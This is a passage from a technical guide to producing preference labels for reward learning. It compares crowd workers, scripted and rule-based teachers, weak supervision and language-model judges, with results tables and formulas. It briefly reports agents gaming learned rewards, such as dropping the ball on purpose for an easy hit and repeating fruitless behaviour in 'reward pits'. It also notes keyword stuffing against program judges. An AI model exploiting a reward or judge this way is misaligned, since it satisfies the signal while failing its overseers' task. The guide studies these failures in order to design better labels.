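|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running (9 datasets) | D4RL score | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
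| Ant in a maze (6 datasets) | D4RL score | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand (9 datasets) | D4RL score | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Boxing | game score | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | game score | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | game score | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | game score | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Q*bert | game score | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Driving: straight road | success rate | 71% | 55% | 62% |
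| Driving: other cars cutting in | success rate | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Driving: left turn | success rate | 53% | 52% | 70% |

On D4RL, the crowd's labels were about as good as scripted ones on locomotion tasks and somewhat worse on tasks where a robot hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The hand-written reward has an advantage here because it is also used to calculate the score. A policy loses points if it gives up distance for a normal gait, as the workers' rules require.

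A poor policy is weak evidence of poor labels, because the result also depends heavily on how the labels are used. With another algorithm, TD3BC, the simplest reward network averaged 74.8 on the nine movement datasets with scripted labels and only 51.9 with the crowd's. A transformer, which can give some moments in a clip more weight than others, raised the crowd's average to 71.8. On one walker dataset, the same crowd labels produced a score of 26 with the simple network and 84 with the transformer. But with IQL on one hopper dataset, the transformer lowered the score from 87 to 23.

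Policies trained on the crowd's labels outscored those trained on scripted labels in all five Atari games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the gap was much smaller than the variation between training runs. The clearest improvement was in Breakout, where the policy trained on crowd labels still scored less than half as much as the one trained on the game's own points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a simple sum of rewards doesn't capture. A scripted teacher also has no basis for choosing between two clips when neither contains any points, whereas a person can see which player is in a better position.

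In driving, the average success rate was 71% with the crowd's labels and 70% with the hand-written reward. The crowd's labels led to lower success rates on two of the three tasks but a higher one on the left turn. In one recorded left turn, the policy trained on the hand-written reward ran into a slow car, while the policy trained on the crowd's labels waited for the car to clear the junction. The researchers describe the crowd's policy as more conservative. It drove more slowly on the straight road (12.6 against 13.7 metres per second) but slightly faster on the left turn.

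### Criteria that help and criteria that mislead

Changing one line of the instructions can reverse the labels. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues normally told contractors to favour passing as many cars as possible. To teach the agent to stay level with traffic, they changed the criterion to avoiding both passing and being passed. Contractors would then reject a clip of the agent overtaking five cars, which they would have preferred under the original criterion.

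The rule for Ant proved more useful than the original reward's bonus for staying upright, possibly because it put posture before speed. The bonus adds points for posture to points for speed, so a fast enough robot can outscore an upright one while toppling over. The contractors' rule ranked an upright robot above a fallen one at any speed. This result comes from one training run with human labels, so it shows that a well-chosen criterion can help, but not how often it will.

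Labellers can also do harm by adding their own criteria. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on nine games, first from recordings of an expert player and then from preference labels. The contractors who gave the labels had no experience of reinforcement learning and were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Policies trained on their labels did better than those trained on scripted labels only in Beamrider, about as well in most of the other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

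In those three games, the reward model learned from people did not match the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous maze, the labellers marked down clips that showed a death, which the game's score does not penalise, and the resulting policy became passive. Ordinary labelling mistakes, which affected 5% to 10% of the human labels, also did particular damage in this game. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart.

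The wording of the instructions may have contributed to the problem with Breakout. The 2017 instructions for that game mentioned hitting the ball before breaking blocks. If the 2018 contractors saw the same text, they may have read the list as an order of importance. In later instructions, Yuan and colleagues told workers that the higher-scoring clip was better.

Ibarz and colleagues expected people to be most useful in games that need a lot of exploration, since a person can reward a promising attempt before it earns any points. Their labellers did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be making progress, but this produced what the researchers call reward pits, where the agent could collect learned reward by repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

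Before adopting a criterion, a designer should ask whether a policy could keep satisfying it while failing at the task. An Ant could stay upright by standing still, but it would lose to any upright Ant that moved, because speed broke the tie. Montezuma's Revenge awards points so rarely that few clips show any progress to weigh against the risk of dying, and a policy can usually avoid dying by doing nothing.

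### Judging separate qualities separately

A strict order of priority among labelling criteria works for driving because a car can be both safe and fast. It works less well for a chatbot that should be helpful and harmless. If harmlessness always comes first, labellers must prefer a refusal to any answer that carries the slightest risk, and if helpfulness comes first, they must prefer detailed instructions for a crime to a refusal.

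Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked labellers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A labeller first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it raised no concern in any category. The labeller then ranked the answers to the same prompt twice, once for each quality. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for advice on becoming a serial killer, and the answer that complies in full ranks higher for helpfulness while the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

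In early discussions with the labelling team, the researchers found that workers struggled with the idea of ranking a dangerous answer highly on any criterion. The researchers therefore wrote two guides, one explaining the harm categories with examples and the other explaining how the two rankings differ.

For comparison, the researchers had workers label the first round of answers with a single overall preference. Workers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, 66.53% on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness. The researchers also inspected 10% of the labels themselves. They approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the combined ones. This suggests that some of the disagreement over a combined label concerns how to weigh the two qualities, which the separate rankings leave out. (How much agreement to expect by chance is a matter for the section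 on agreement.)

The quality control behind these figures was strict. A local labelling company tested about 200 candidates against answer keys, and the project kept the 70 who scored at least 90%. The company's reviewers checked every finished batch, and the researchers then checked a sample of at least a tenth of it. They accepted a batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels, and rejecting one required two researchers. They did not require complete agreement because it would cost too much and might train the workers to copy the researchers' biases. Workers raised unclear cases at regular, sometimes daily, meetings.

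Somebody still has to weigh the two qualities against each other, but that can happen during training, when changing the balance needs no new labels. Dai and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second model, which scores harm, on the safety labels. The training algorithm then set the weight of the harm penalty automatically, in the same way as the requirement weights in the previous section. After three rounds, which included new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. A policy trained on the combined labels became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less.

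Separate labels are useful for robots too. Yuan and colleagues had workers compare walking robots on speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and resemblance to a human. A user could then ask the trained policy for, say, high speed and a low torso, and change the request while the robot was walking. In a small blind test with videos at three levels of human resemblance, all five viewers identified the most human-like walk and four identified the least human-like. The labels were not fully separate, though. Under the definition of stride, workers had to mark a falling or shaking robot as weaker however long its steps, so the stride label partly measured stability.

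### How much the written rules leave open

No set of criteria covers every pair. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, borrow the idea of judicial discretion to describe the decisions that criteria leave open. In one example, a user reports tiredness and trouble concentrating. Three reasonable principles apply: be accurate, refer the user to an expert, and avoid causing anxiety. Three labellers who each put a different principle first could respectively prefer a list of possible illnesses, advice to see a doctor, and reassurance, and all would be following the principles.

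The researchers sort pairs of answers into three groups. In a consensus case, every relevant principle favours the same answer. In a conflict case, at least two principles favour different answers. In an indifference case, no principle clearly favours either. They measure how often labellers have to use their own judgement, which principles labellers prioritise when two conflict, and how often labellers go against a consensus.

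They applied these measures to two public safety datasets, Anthropic's hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, which comes from the Peking University group behind *Safe RLHF*. A large share of the pairs fell into the conflict and indifference groups, and labellers often contradicted principles that all favoured the same response. Buyl and colleagues call this use of discretion arbitrary. That may be too harsh, since labellers on such projects typically get limited instructions and can hardly be blamed for breaking rules they were not shown. Still, a published list of principles can be a poor guide to which responses labellers prefer. Reward models trained on the human labels closely reproduced the labellers' priorities, but language models trained with those reward models did not always do so.

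*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that a longer list of principles would not solve this, because applying a general principle to a particular case always takes a further judgement. Razeghi adds that this judgement may be hidden in the instructions, in a tie-breaking rule or in the way a project combines several people's votes. Since the final label shows only which answer won, Razeghi recommends recording why one principle overrode another, as a judge does in a written opinion. The paper draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and presents no new labelling data.

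In a crowd project, this costs least during a pilot, when the designer can sort a few hundred pairs into consensus, conflict and indifference before hiring anyone. With the walking robot, a pair in which one robot stays up longer and the other gets further is a conflict that rule 3 doesn't settle. If such pairs are common, the designer should decide which test comes first and add that decision to the instructions, with an example. If they are rare, letting workers decide will do little harm.

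### What labellers should assume about the agent

Even complete criteria leave unstated how reliably labellers should assume the trained system will behave. For example, a labeller might compare two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff edge and the other on a longer road inland. The car drives perfectly in both. The cliff road is better if the trained car will always drive this well, but much worse if it will sometimes swerve.

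Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied the effect of this assumption, first in a simulation. An agent on a 49-square grid earned 200 points for reaching a goal, lost 1 point per move, and lost 200 points for stepping onto either of two cliff squares. The researchers made the agent move at random some of the time and generated preference labels from an artificial labeller that assumed a certain rate of random moves. The table shows the average return after training.

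| Rate the labeller assumed | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the agent was clumsy and the labeller assumed it was not, the policy learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off. Too much caution also lowered the return, from 7.92 to 1.71 when the labeller assumed a 30% slip rate for an agent that never slipped. For clumsy agents, the correct assumption had only a small advantage over assuming the agent never slipped.

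The researchers also derived a limit on the damage. Suppose that a labeller misjudges the long-run value of one action by $\delta$, and that labels are otherwise free of noise and the policy obeys all of them. Then

$$J_{\text{mistaken}} \geq J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $J$ is the policy's expected return and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a misjudgement of 1 point can cost up to 100 points, because the policy may repeat the mistake many times.

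Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real labellers make such assumptions by recruiting 259 people online to compare clips of simulated driving. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. After quality checks and some random removal to even out the groups, 46 people remained in each.

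People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for the cautious clips than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

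The researchers recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limitations, such as an unusually wide turning circle, and showing them recent examples of its behaviour as training proceeds. This is in tension with the 2017 instruction to judge only what happens in the clip. The better choice depends on how the project will interpret the labels. The reward model described in the first section adds up rewards within a segment, so its labels should reflect what the segment shows. Dandekar and colleagues used a training method that treats each label as a judgement of how good the agent's decisions were, which depends on what the agent is likely to do next. Either way, the instructions should specify which judgement labellers should make, because labellers without guidance will apply assumptions from whatever driving they last saw.

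## Building a program-based teacher

A program applies the same criteria to every pair and costs almost nothing per label, but someone has to specify those criteria completely. A scripted teacher is the easiest kind to build because a known reward function already contains the criteria, so the program only has to add up the rewards.

### The scripted teachers in B-Pref

Lee and colleagues wanted scripted teachers that make some of the errors people make. Their program takes two segments and the true reward of every step, and works in this order:

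1. Add up the true reward in each segment. If even the higher total is below a skip threshold, discard the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth comparing in either clip.
2. If the totals differ by less than an equality threshold, record "equal".
3. Otherwise, choose a segment at random, with probabilities from a Bradley–Terry model.
4. With a small probability $\epsilon$, the flip rate, record the opposite of that choice.

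The Bradley–Terry model in step 3 has two extra settings:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G_1 - G_2)}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^i$$

Here $r_t^i$ is the true reward at step $t$ of segment $i$, and $H$ is the number of steps in a segment. The rationality constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher chooses the segment with the higher discounted total. When $\beta$ is 0, both segments are equally likely to be chosen, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the teacher always chooses the higher total. The discount $\gamma$ imitates a short memory by giving the last step a weight of 1, the step before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on. It affects only the choice in step 3 of the procedure, since steps 1 and 2 use the undiscounted totals.

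Reward scales differ widely between tasks, so one fixed threshold would not suit them all. Lee and colleagues instead set each threshold to 10% of the current policy's average total reward per segment, so it rises as the policy improves. The design assumes that rewards are not negative. In a task that only subtracts points, both totals would always be below zero, and step 1 would discard every pair even with a skip threshold of zero.

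The benchmark has six standard teachers. The Oracle makes no errors, and each of the other five differs from it in one setting. Two invented segments of five steps illustrate the differences. Segment A has falling rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which total 2.8. Segment B has rising rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which total 2.6. In this example, the current policy earns 3.0 in an average segment, so a 10% threshold is 0.3.

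| Teacher | Settings | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$, both thresholds 0 | A |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | A with probability 0.55, otherwise B |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A with probability 0.90, otherwise B |
| Skip | skip threshold at 10% | A, because 2.8 is above 0.3 |
| Equal | equality threshold at 10% | equal, because the gap of 0.2 is below 0.3 |
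| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | B, because the discounted totals are 2.13 and 2.28 |

One list in the paper's appendix gives the Mistake teacher a flip rate of 0, but the main text and Lee and colleagues' released code both use 0.1. The Myopic teacher favours recent steps more strongly than this example suggests. In the 50-step segments the benchmark uses for walking robots, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

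Stoc and Mistake both produce wrong labels, but Stoc's fall mostly on close pairs. When the totals differ by 5, Stoc picks the worse segment about once in 150 comparisons, while Mistake still does so once in ten. A real labeller probably makes both kinds of error. Lee and colleagues note that the settings are easy to combine, but they changed one at a time to isolate each effect, which a later section describes.

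The amount of noise in Stoc also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the behaviour, but it raises the probability of choosing A from 0.55 to 0.88. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) therefore rescales the true reward in each task until the average preference probability is 0.9, which makes the noise comparable between tasks.

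Apart from the short memory, nothing in these teachers' criteria differs from the true reward. The people who marked down deaths in Montezuma's Revenge applied their own criterion, which no setting of this program imitates.

### Turning the walking rules into code

A new task has no true reward for a program to read, so the programmer has to start from written criteria. Some of the rules that Yuan and colleagues gave their crowd are easy to program. When a robot hand opens a door, the clip with the larger door angle wins, and if the angles are the same, the faster opening wins. The simulator records the angle, so a few lines of code can apply these rules. The hammering rules are harder to program because they can conflict. The clip with the deeper nail wins, and a clip in which the hammer slips from the hand is the worse choice, but the rules don't specify which clip wins if the hammer slips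 in the one with the deeper nail.

The rules for the walking robot leave much more to the programmer, because they put normal walking ahead of distance but don't specify how to measure either. The table gives one way to measure each phrase. The numbers are illustrative, and a real project would choose its own by testing the program on clips that people had already labelled.

| Phrase in the rules | What the program measures | Setting |
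|---|---|---|
| Goes further | forward speed times 0.008 seconds, added up over all steps | tie margin of 0.25 m |
| About to fall | torso height and lean | below 1.0 m or beyond 0.6 radians at any step |
| Walking on one leg | which foot carries the robot | the same foot for over 1 second |
| Slipping | sideways travel of a foot that is on the ground | over 10 cm |
| Normal posture for longer | time without any of these faults | tie margin of 0.25 s |

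The threshold for "about to fall" has to be stricter than the simulator's own limits of 0.8 metres and one radian, because a robot that reaches those has already fallen. But if a fast, stable stride involves a lean of 0.65 radians, a threshold below that will make the program mark down every fast walker. This is a **systematic error**, meaning it is always in the same direction, so collecting more labels does not average it out.

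Writing the code also forces decisions that the crowd could leave open:

- **Energy.** No rule covers the stated goal of low energy use, but a program can read the torques and could use them to break ties. It would then disagree with the crowd on pairs that the crowd called equal.
- **Longer or further.** If one abnormal walker stays up longer and the other gets further, copying the crowd's "or" into the code makes both of them winners. Putting posture first favours a robot that stands rigid until it tips over. Putting distance first favours one that throws itself forwards. The program can also abstain, at the cost of many labels early in training, when most clips are bad.
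- **Standing still.** A motionless robot shows none of the listed faults. The program would therefore treat it as a normal walker and prefer it to a robot that covers three metres and then stumbles. A worker would be unlikely to call standing still "walking normally", but the program needs a minimum speed.
- **Everything else that looks wrong.** Workers can add to the rules' two examples of abnormal walking from what they know about walking. To the program, anything not on the list is normal, including a robot that shuffles along on its knees.

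No threshold can catch a fault that isn't on the programmer's list. The programmer can only add such faults as they appear, and they will, because a policy earns more reward when it finds an unlisted way to cover ground quickly.

With these decisions made, the program is short:

1. If a recording is incomplete, abstain.
2. If exactly one robot shows a fault, or averages less than 0.2 metres per second, the other robot wins.
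3. If neither does, the robot that goes further wins, provided the difference is more than 0.25 metres. Otherwise, the answer is "equal".
4. If both do, compare fault-free time and distance. A robot that is ahead on one and not behind on the other wins. If each robot is ahead on one, abstain. If neither is ahead on either, the answer is "equal".

The next table applies the program to three invented pairs of four-second, 500-step clips. The last column shows the answer an error-free scripted teacher would give using the original *Walker2D* reward, which at each step is the forward speed plus 1 point for being upright. The totals omit the effort penalty, which is at most 3 points per clip.

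| Robot A | Robot B | Rule-based teacher | Scripted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 m, no faults | 5.4 m, leaning 0.8 radians at the end | A | B, by 1,175 to 888 |
| 4.0 m, no faults | 4.1 m, no faults | equal | B, by 1,013 to 1,000 |
| 1.2 m, fault-free for 3.0 s | 2.6 m, fault-free for 1.8 s | abstain | B, by 825 to 650 |

In the first pair, the original reward counts a lean of 0.8 radians as fully upright and gives credit for the extra distance. The rules rank normal walking above distance, so no amount of extra distance makes up for the lean.

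### Ranked criteria in practice

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, built a general teacher of this type, called HERON. An expert ranks the available measurements by importance. The program compares two stretches of behaviour on the most important one and stops if they differ by more than a margin. Otherwise, it moves on to the next measurement. The margin is one standard deviation of that measurement in the collected data. If no measurement settles the comparison, the program discards the pair. (Keeping such pairs as ties made almost no difference to training, although Lee and colleagues found "equal" labels more useful than forced choices on a four-legged walking robot.)

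The main test was a simulated road network with four sets of traffic lights and six measurements, such as queue length and waiting time. For comparison, the researchers trained policies on weighted sums of the same measurements. Each weight was a fixed fraction of the one before it, and they tried ten fractions. HERON's policies scored significantly higher than these on the benchmark's own reward (p < 0.005). They also scored higher than policies trained directly on that reward, perhaps because a weighted sum can obscure a large change in a single measurement. Changing the order of the criteria changed the behaviour as intended. For example, putting waiting time second shortened the waits.

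A ranking also takes less tuning than a set of weights. An automatic search for good weights that wasn't given the order of importance needed 5 to 15 times as many rounds of tuning as HERON.

HERON's results were weaker on four simulated robots whose rewards have no natural order of importance. The true reward produced scores of 0.86 to 1.0. HERON matched it on two robots but scored 0.62 against 0.94 on the running robot. HERON still scored slightly higher than the hand-weighted rewards on all four. Bukharin and colleagues recommend the method only where measurements are easy to obtain and a person can rank them. For criteria of nearly equal importance, they suggest randomly swapping the order in some comparisons.

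### Whether the program is already a reward function

One objection to program-based teachers is that a program able to tell which of two clips is better could be used directly as the reward, without labels or a reward model. This is true of a scripted teacher, because the program reads a finished reward function. For a rule-based teacher, it depends on whether each fault is visible in a single step.

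Suppose first that all of them are, as a lean of more than 0.6 radians is. Let $v_t$ be the forward speed at step $t$, and let $f_t$ be 1 if that step shows a fault and 0 if it doesn't. Then consider the step-wise reward

$$r_t = v_t - C f_t$$

If speeds range from 0 to 5 metres per second, a clip of 500 steps can earn at most 2,500 points for speed. Set the penalty $C$ to 2,501. The totals then rank clips as follows:

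- If only one clip contains a fault, it loses at least 2,501 points, more than speed could ever earn back, so the other clip wins.
- If neither contains a fault, the totals depend only on speed, so the robot that goes further wins.
- If both contain faults, the clip with fewer faulty steps wins, and distance breaks ties.

These are the rules for the walking robot, except for the tie margins, the abstentions and the minimum speed. When both walkers are abnormal, posture takes priority over distance. A programmer whose criteria are all like these could therefore write the reward in one line.

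Such a reward would be hard to learn from, however. A robot that walks at 2 metres per second and shows a fault in one step out of every 1,000 loses an average of 2.5 points per step to the penalty and gains only 2 from its speed, so it would score higher by standing still. A reward model only has to reproduce the order of the clips in the data, and a much milder penalty may be enough for that. Fitting the model to the labels would then find a workable weight for the penalty.

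The one-line reward fails when a fault takes several steps to see. Walking on one leg is such a fault, since every normal stride includes moments on one leg. Imagine three clips of four steps each, all at the same speed, and suppose that the reward depends only on which foot carries the robot, with $a$ points for the left foot and $b$ for the right:

- Normal walking (left, right, left, right) earns $2a + 2b$.
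- Hopping on the left leg earns $4a$.
- Hopping on the right leg earns $4b$.

The two hopping totals average $2a + 2b$, the same as the total for normal walking. Normal walking therefore can't score higher than both kinds of hopping for any values of $a$ and $b$, although the rules require it to.

On a real robot, a hop would usually differ from a stride in other ways too. For example, the free leg might hang still, and a step-wise reward could penalise that. But a still leg would only be an indirect sign of hopping, and a policy could learn to swing the free leg while it hopped.

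The programmer can get round the problem by giving the reward function an extra input, a timer that counts how long the same foot has carried the robot. The fault is then visible in a single step, and the penalty works again. The same method works for any rule that a program can check by reading a clip from beginning to end, because extra inputs can store whatever the program needs to remember. The objection is therefore largely right in principle. Someone still has to define good behaviour for a program-based teacher, which mainly saves the work of setting weights.

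In the hopping example, a reward model that scores one step at a time and adds up the scores can't learn the rule about one leg, even from perfect labels, unless it also receives the timer. Another remedy is a reward model that reads many steps together, like the transformer Yuan and colleagues tested.

A program can abstain from ranking a pair of clips, whereas a reward function gives every clip a total and so ranks every pair, even when the criteria conflict because one robot stays up longer and the other gets further. A reward model trained on the program's labels will also rank such pairs, by generalizing from the pairs the program did decide. If such pairs are common, it is worth having people label some of them.

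### Tie margins that contradict each other

A tie margin can make the program's labels contradict each other. If three normal walkers, A, B and C, cover 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 metres and the margin is 0.25 metres, the program labels A equal to B and B equal to C, but C better than A. No set of totals fits all three labels, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C.

In this case, the contradiction does little harm. If the three totals can take any values, the loss is lowest when C is about 1.5 points above A and B is halfway between them. The predicted probability is then 82% for preferring C to A and 68% for preferring B to A, even though the program labelled A and B equal. The reward model therefore recovers the true order of the distances.

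Margins cause more problems when criteria are ranked. Suppose posture ranks above distance, and a difference of up to 0.25 seconds in fault-free time counts as a tie.

| Robot | Fault-free time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 s | 1.0 m |
| B | 2.8 s | 2.0 m |
| C | 2.6 s | 3.0 m |

B beats A because their fault-free times count as tied and B goes further. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because A's fault-free time is 0.4 seconds longer. These labels form a cycle, and the loss is lowest when all three robots get the same total reward, so the reward model learns nothing from them. Any teacher that applies margins to a ranked list of criteria can produce such cycles. HERON is one such teacher, and its results show that cycles don't necessarily prevent learning.

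The walking program above avoids this circle by abstaining on A and C, because each robot is ahead on one measurement. A simpler fix is to round fault-free times to the nearest half-second before comparing them. Two robots that both tie with a third then also tie with each other. The drawback is that 2.74 and 2.76 seconds count as different, since they round to 2.5 and 3.0.

### Combining many weak rules for text

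Ranked criteria can work for text if people have already rated every answer on each criterion. Bukharin and colleagues used a public dataset with human ratings for correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and ranked the five qualities in that order. Without such ratings, a program can measure only surface features, such as length. Each feature alone is a poor guide to quality, so programs usually combine many of them.

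This approach is called **weak supervision**. A programmer writes several short rules, known as labelling functions, each of which picks one of two answers or abstains. A **label model** then combines their votes. If the rules make their errors independently, each vote counts in proportion to the rule's log-odds of being right:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i z_i \log \frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that answer 1 is better, and $a_i$ is the accuracy of rule $i$. The vote $z_i$ is 1 for answer 1, −1 for answer 2, and 0 if the rule abstains.

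*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to four preference datasets. Some of its rules favoured answers that were longer, harder to read, less varied in vocabulary or more positive in tone, or that contained more numbers. Others checked for typical phrases or offensive words. On Anthropic's hh-rlhf data, the length rule was right 52.4% of the time, the vocabulary rule 53.7% and the offensive-word rule 60.0%. If all three favour the same answer, the formula gives it a 66% chance of being the better one. If the length rule favours the other answer, the chance falls to 61%.

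The independence assumption is doubtful here. Longer texts repeat more words, so the length and vocabulary rules partly measure the same thing, and the formula counts it twice. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) reports that minor violations of the assumption make little practical difference. It also estimates that measuring the accuracy of the rules takes hundreds to thousands of labelled examples. That fits the weak rules on hh-rlhf, where it takes about 1,800 labels to be reasonably confident that an accuracy of 52.4% is better than guessing. The offensive-word rule was accurate but applied to only 1.3% of the pairs.

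Hauptvogel and colleagues kept a small share of each dataset's original labels and fitted the label model to them. They then used the label model to label other pairs, and trained one reward model on the kept labels alone and others on the kept labels plus varying numbers of new ones. The results below are F1 scores, a measure similar to accuracy, and the last column gives the best result.

| Dataset (source of the original labels) | Accuracy of label model | Original labels | Score without weak labels | Best score with weak labels |
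|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf (people) | 53.0% | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| hh-rlhf (people) | 53.0% | 14,472 | 59.5 | no improvement |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 56.6% | 2,419 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated (GPT-4) | 64.5% | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| MT-Bench (people) | 67.8% | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

Weak labels helped when original labels were scarce, but they helped less as the number of original labels grew. On the first three datasets, adding a few hundred to about two thousand of the most confident weak labels usually worked best, and adding many more often made the reward model worse than adding none. On MT-Bench, however, the best result came from adding 16,522 pairs of new answers that the researchers had generated for the label model to compare. That result is uncertain because the test set had only 386 examples. All the best scores are also somewhat inflated because the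 researchers picked them from many runs on the same test examples.

The label model combined the rules, but on MT-Bench and the recalculated UltraFeedback data it was slightly less accurate than the length rule alone would have been, even with a coin toss whenever the length rule abstained. A reward model trained on those labels would mostly learn to score long answers higher. None of the rules checked facts. When one user asked for the year Nebraska joined the union, the label model ranked "What year?" above the correct answer, "1867".

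Language models can now write better rules than these. In *Codifying the Judge* (September 2026), Huang, Qiu and Sala describe PAJAMA, a system first presented in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 small programs based on ten sets of criteria, such as logical coherence. Each program scores both answers and abstains if the difference between the scores is below a set margin. They used 500 labelled examples to set each program's margin, drop the weak programs and fit a label model to the rest.

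Fewer than twenty programs remained for each dataset. Across five preference datasets, they agreed with the reference labels 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, the best language-model labeller tested. They performed as well as a 13-billion-parameter language model and ran 47 times as fast. A reward model trained on the programs' labels did better on RewardBench than one trained on a commercial language model's labels, which had cost about 50 times as much in fees.

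The programs can also pass a pair to a language model when too many of them abstain or disagree. With OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, this combination was 5 percentage points more accurate than the model alone and nearly three times as fast.

A program can also be written for a single question. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a language model writes programs for each search topic, and these label any number of documents as relevant or not. On three standard test collections, the programs agreed with professional assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, at a one-time cost of less than $0.50 per topic. The task is easier than judging preferences, because documents on a topic tend to share its vocabulary. The researchers have not yet tested how well the programs resist keyword stuffing, which is packing a text with the words a program counts. This matters more in training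 than in search, because a policy rewarded for certain words will learn to use them.

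## Using a language model as the labeller

A language model can be given criteria in prose, whereas a rule-based teacher can apply only those that a programmer has turned into measurements. The crowd's rules for the walking robot could go into a prompt unchanged, even though they leave "abnormally" undefined. The prompt could also include an instruction to prefer the more accurate answer, which none of the surface rules for text could check. But the criteria would still have gaps. A programmer has to fill them before the code will run, while a language model may fill them with its own interpretation without indicating it. If that interpretation is wrong, thousands of labels can be wrong in the same direction.

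### From prompt to label

A typical prompt contains the criteria, the two items marked A and B, and a request to name the better one. The model answers with a letter, often after writing its reasoning. Since a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, a program can also read the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1.

The loss from the first section can use such a probability as its label. If the model gives A 70%, the label is (0.7, 0.3). In the earlier example, the reward model already predicted 88.1% for the first segment, so a plain vote for that segment would widen the gap between the two totals. The softer label instead narrows the gap, with a gradient of 0.181, towards 0.85, where the prediction is 70%. This helps only if the probabilities carry information. If a model gives 99% to every choice, its probabilities add almost nothing to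 the letter alone.

Language models also tend to favour an item because of its place in the prompt, a tendency known as **position bias**. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the items in opposite orders. Suppose that $d$ is the model's preference for A on the log-odds scale, and that coming first adds $b$. If $p_1$ is the probability of choosing A when A comes first, and $p_2$ the probability when it comes second, then

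$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = d + b, \qquad \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = d - b$$

The average of the two log-odds is $d$, so the bias cancels. With $d = 0.3$ and $b = 0.9$, the model chooses A 77% of the time when A comes first and 35% when it comes second, and the corrected figure is 57%. Averaging the two probabilities is simpler and gives 56%. Under this assumption, the averaged probability is always above 50% for the preferred item, but it understates the preference when the bias is strong.

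If the model returns only letters, the two answers may contradict each other. The program then has to record a tie or discard the pair, and both calls cost money either way.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a bias that depends on the answer itself, such as a preference for long answers. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) looked for the source of position and length bias inside open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found internal directions that can be used to switch off both. It warns that the same directions could also be used to strengthen the biases. The method requires access to a model's weights, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

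Combining several answers reduces random errors. If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. Three samples from one model rarely err independently, because they share the model's interpretation of the criteria. Errors from different models may be more independent.

### Human and AI feedback compared in 2023

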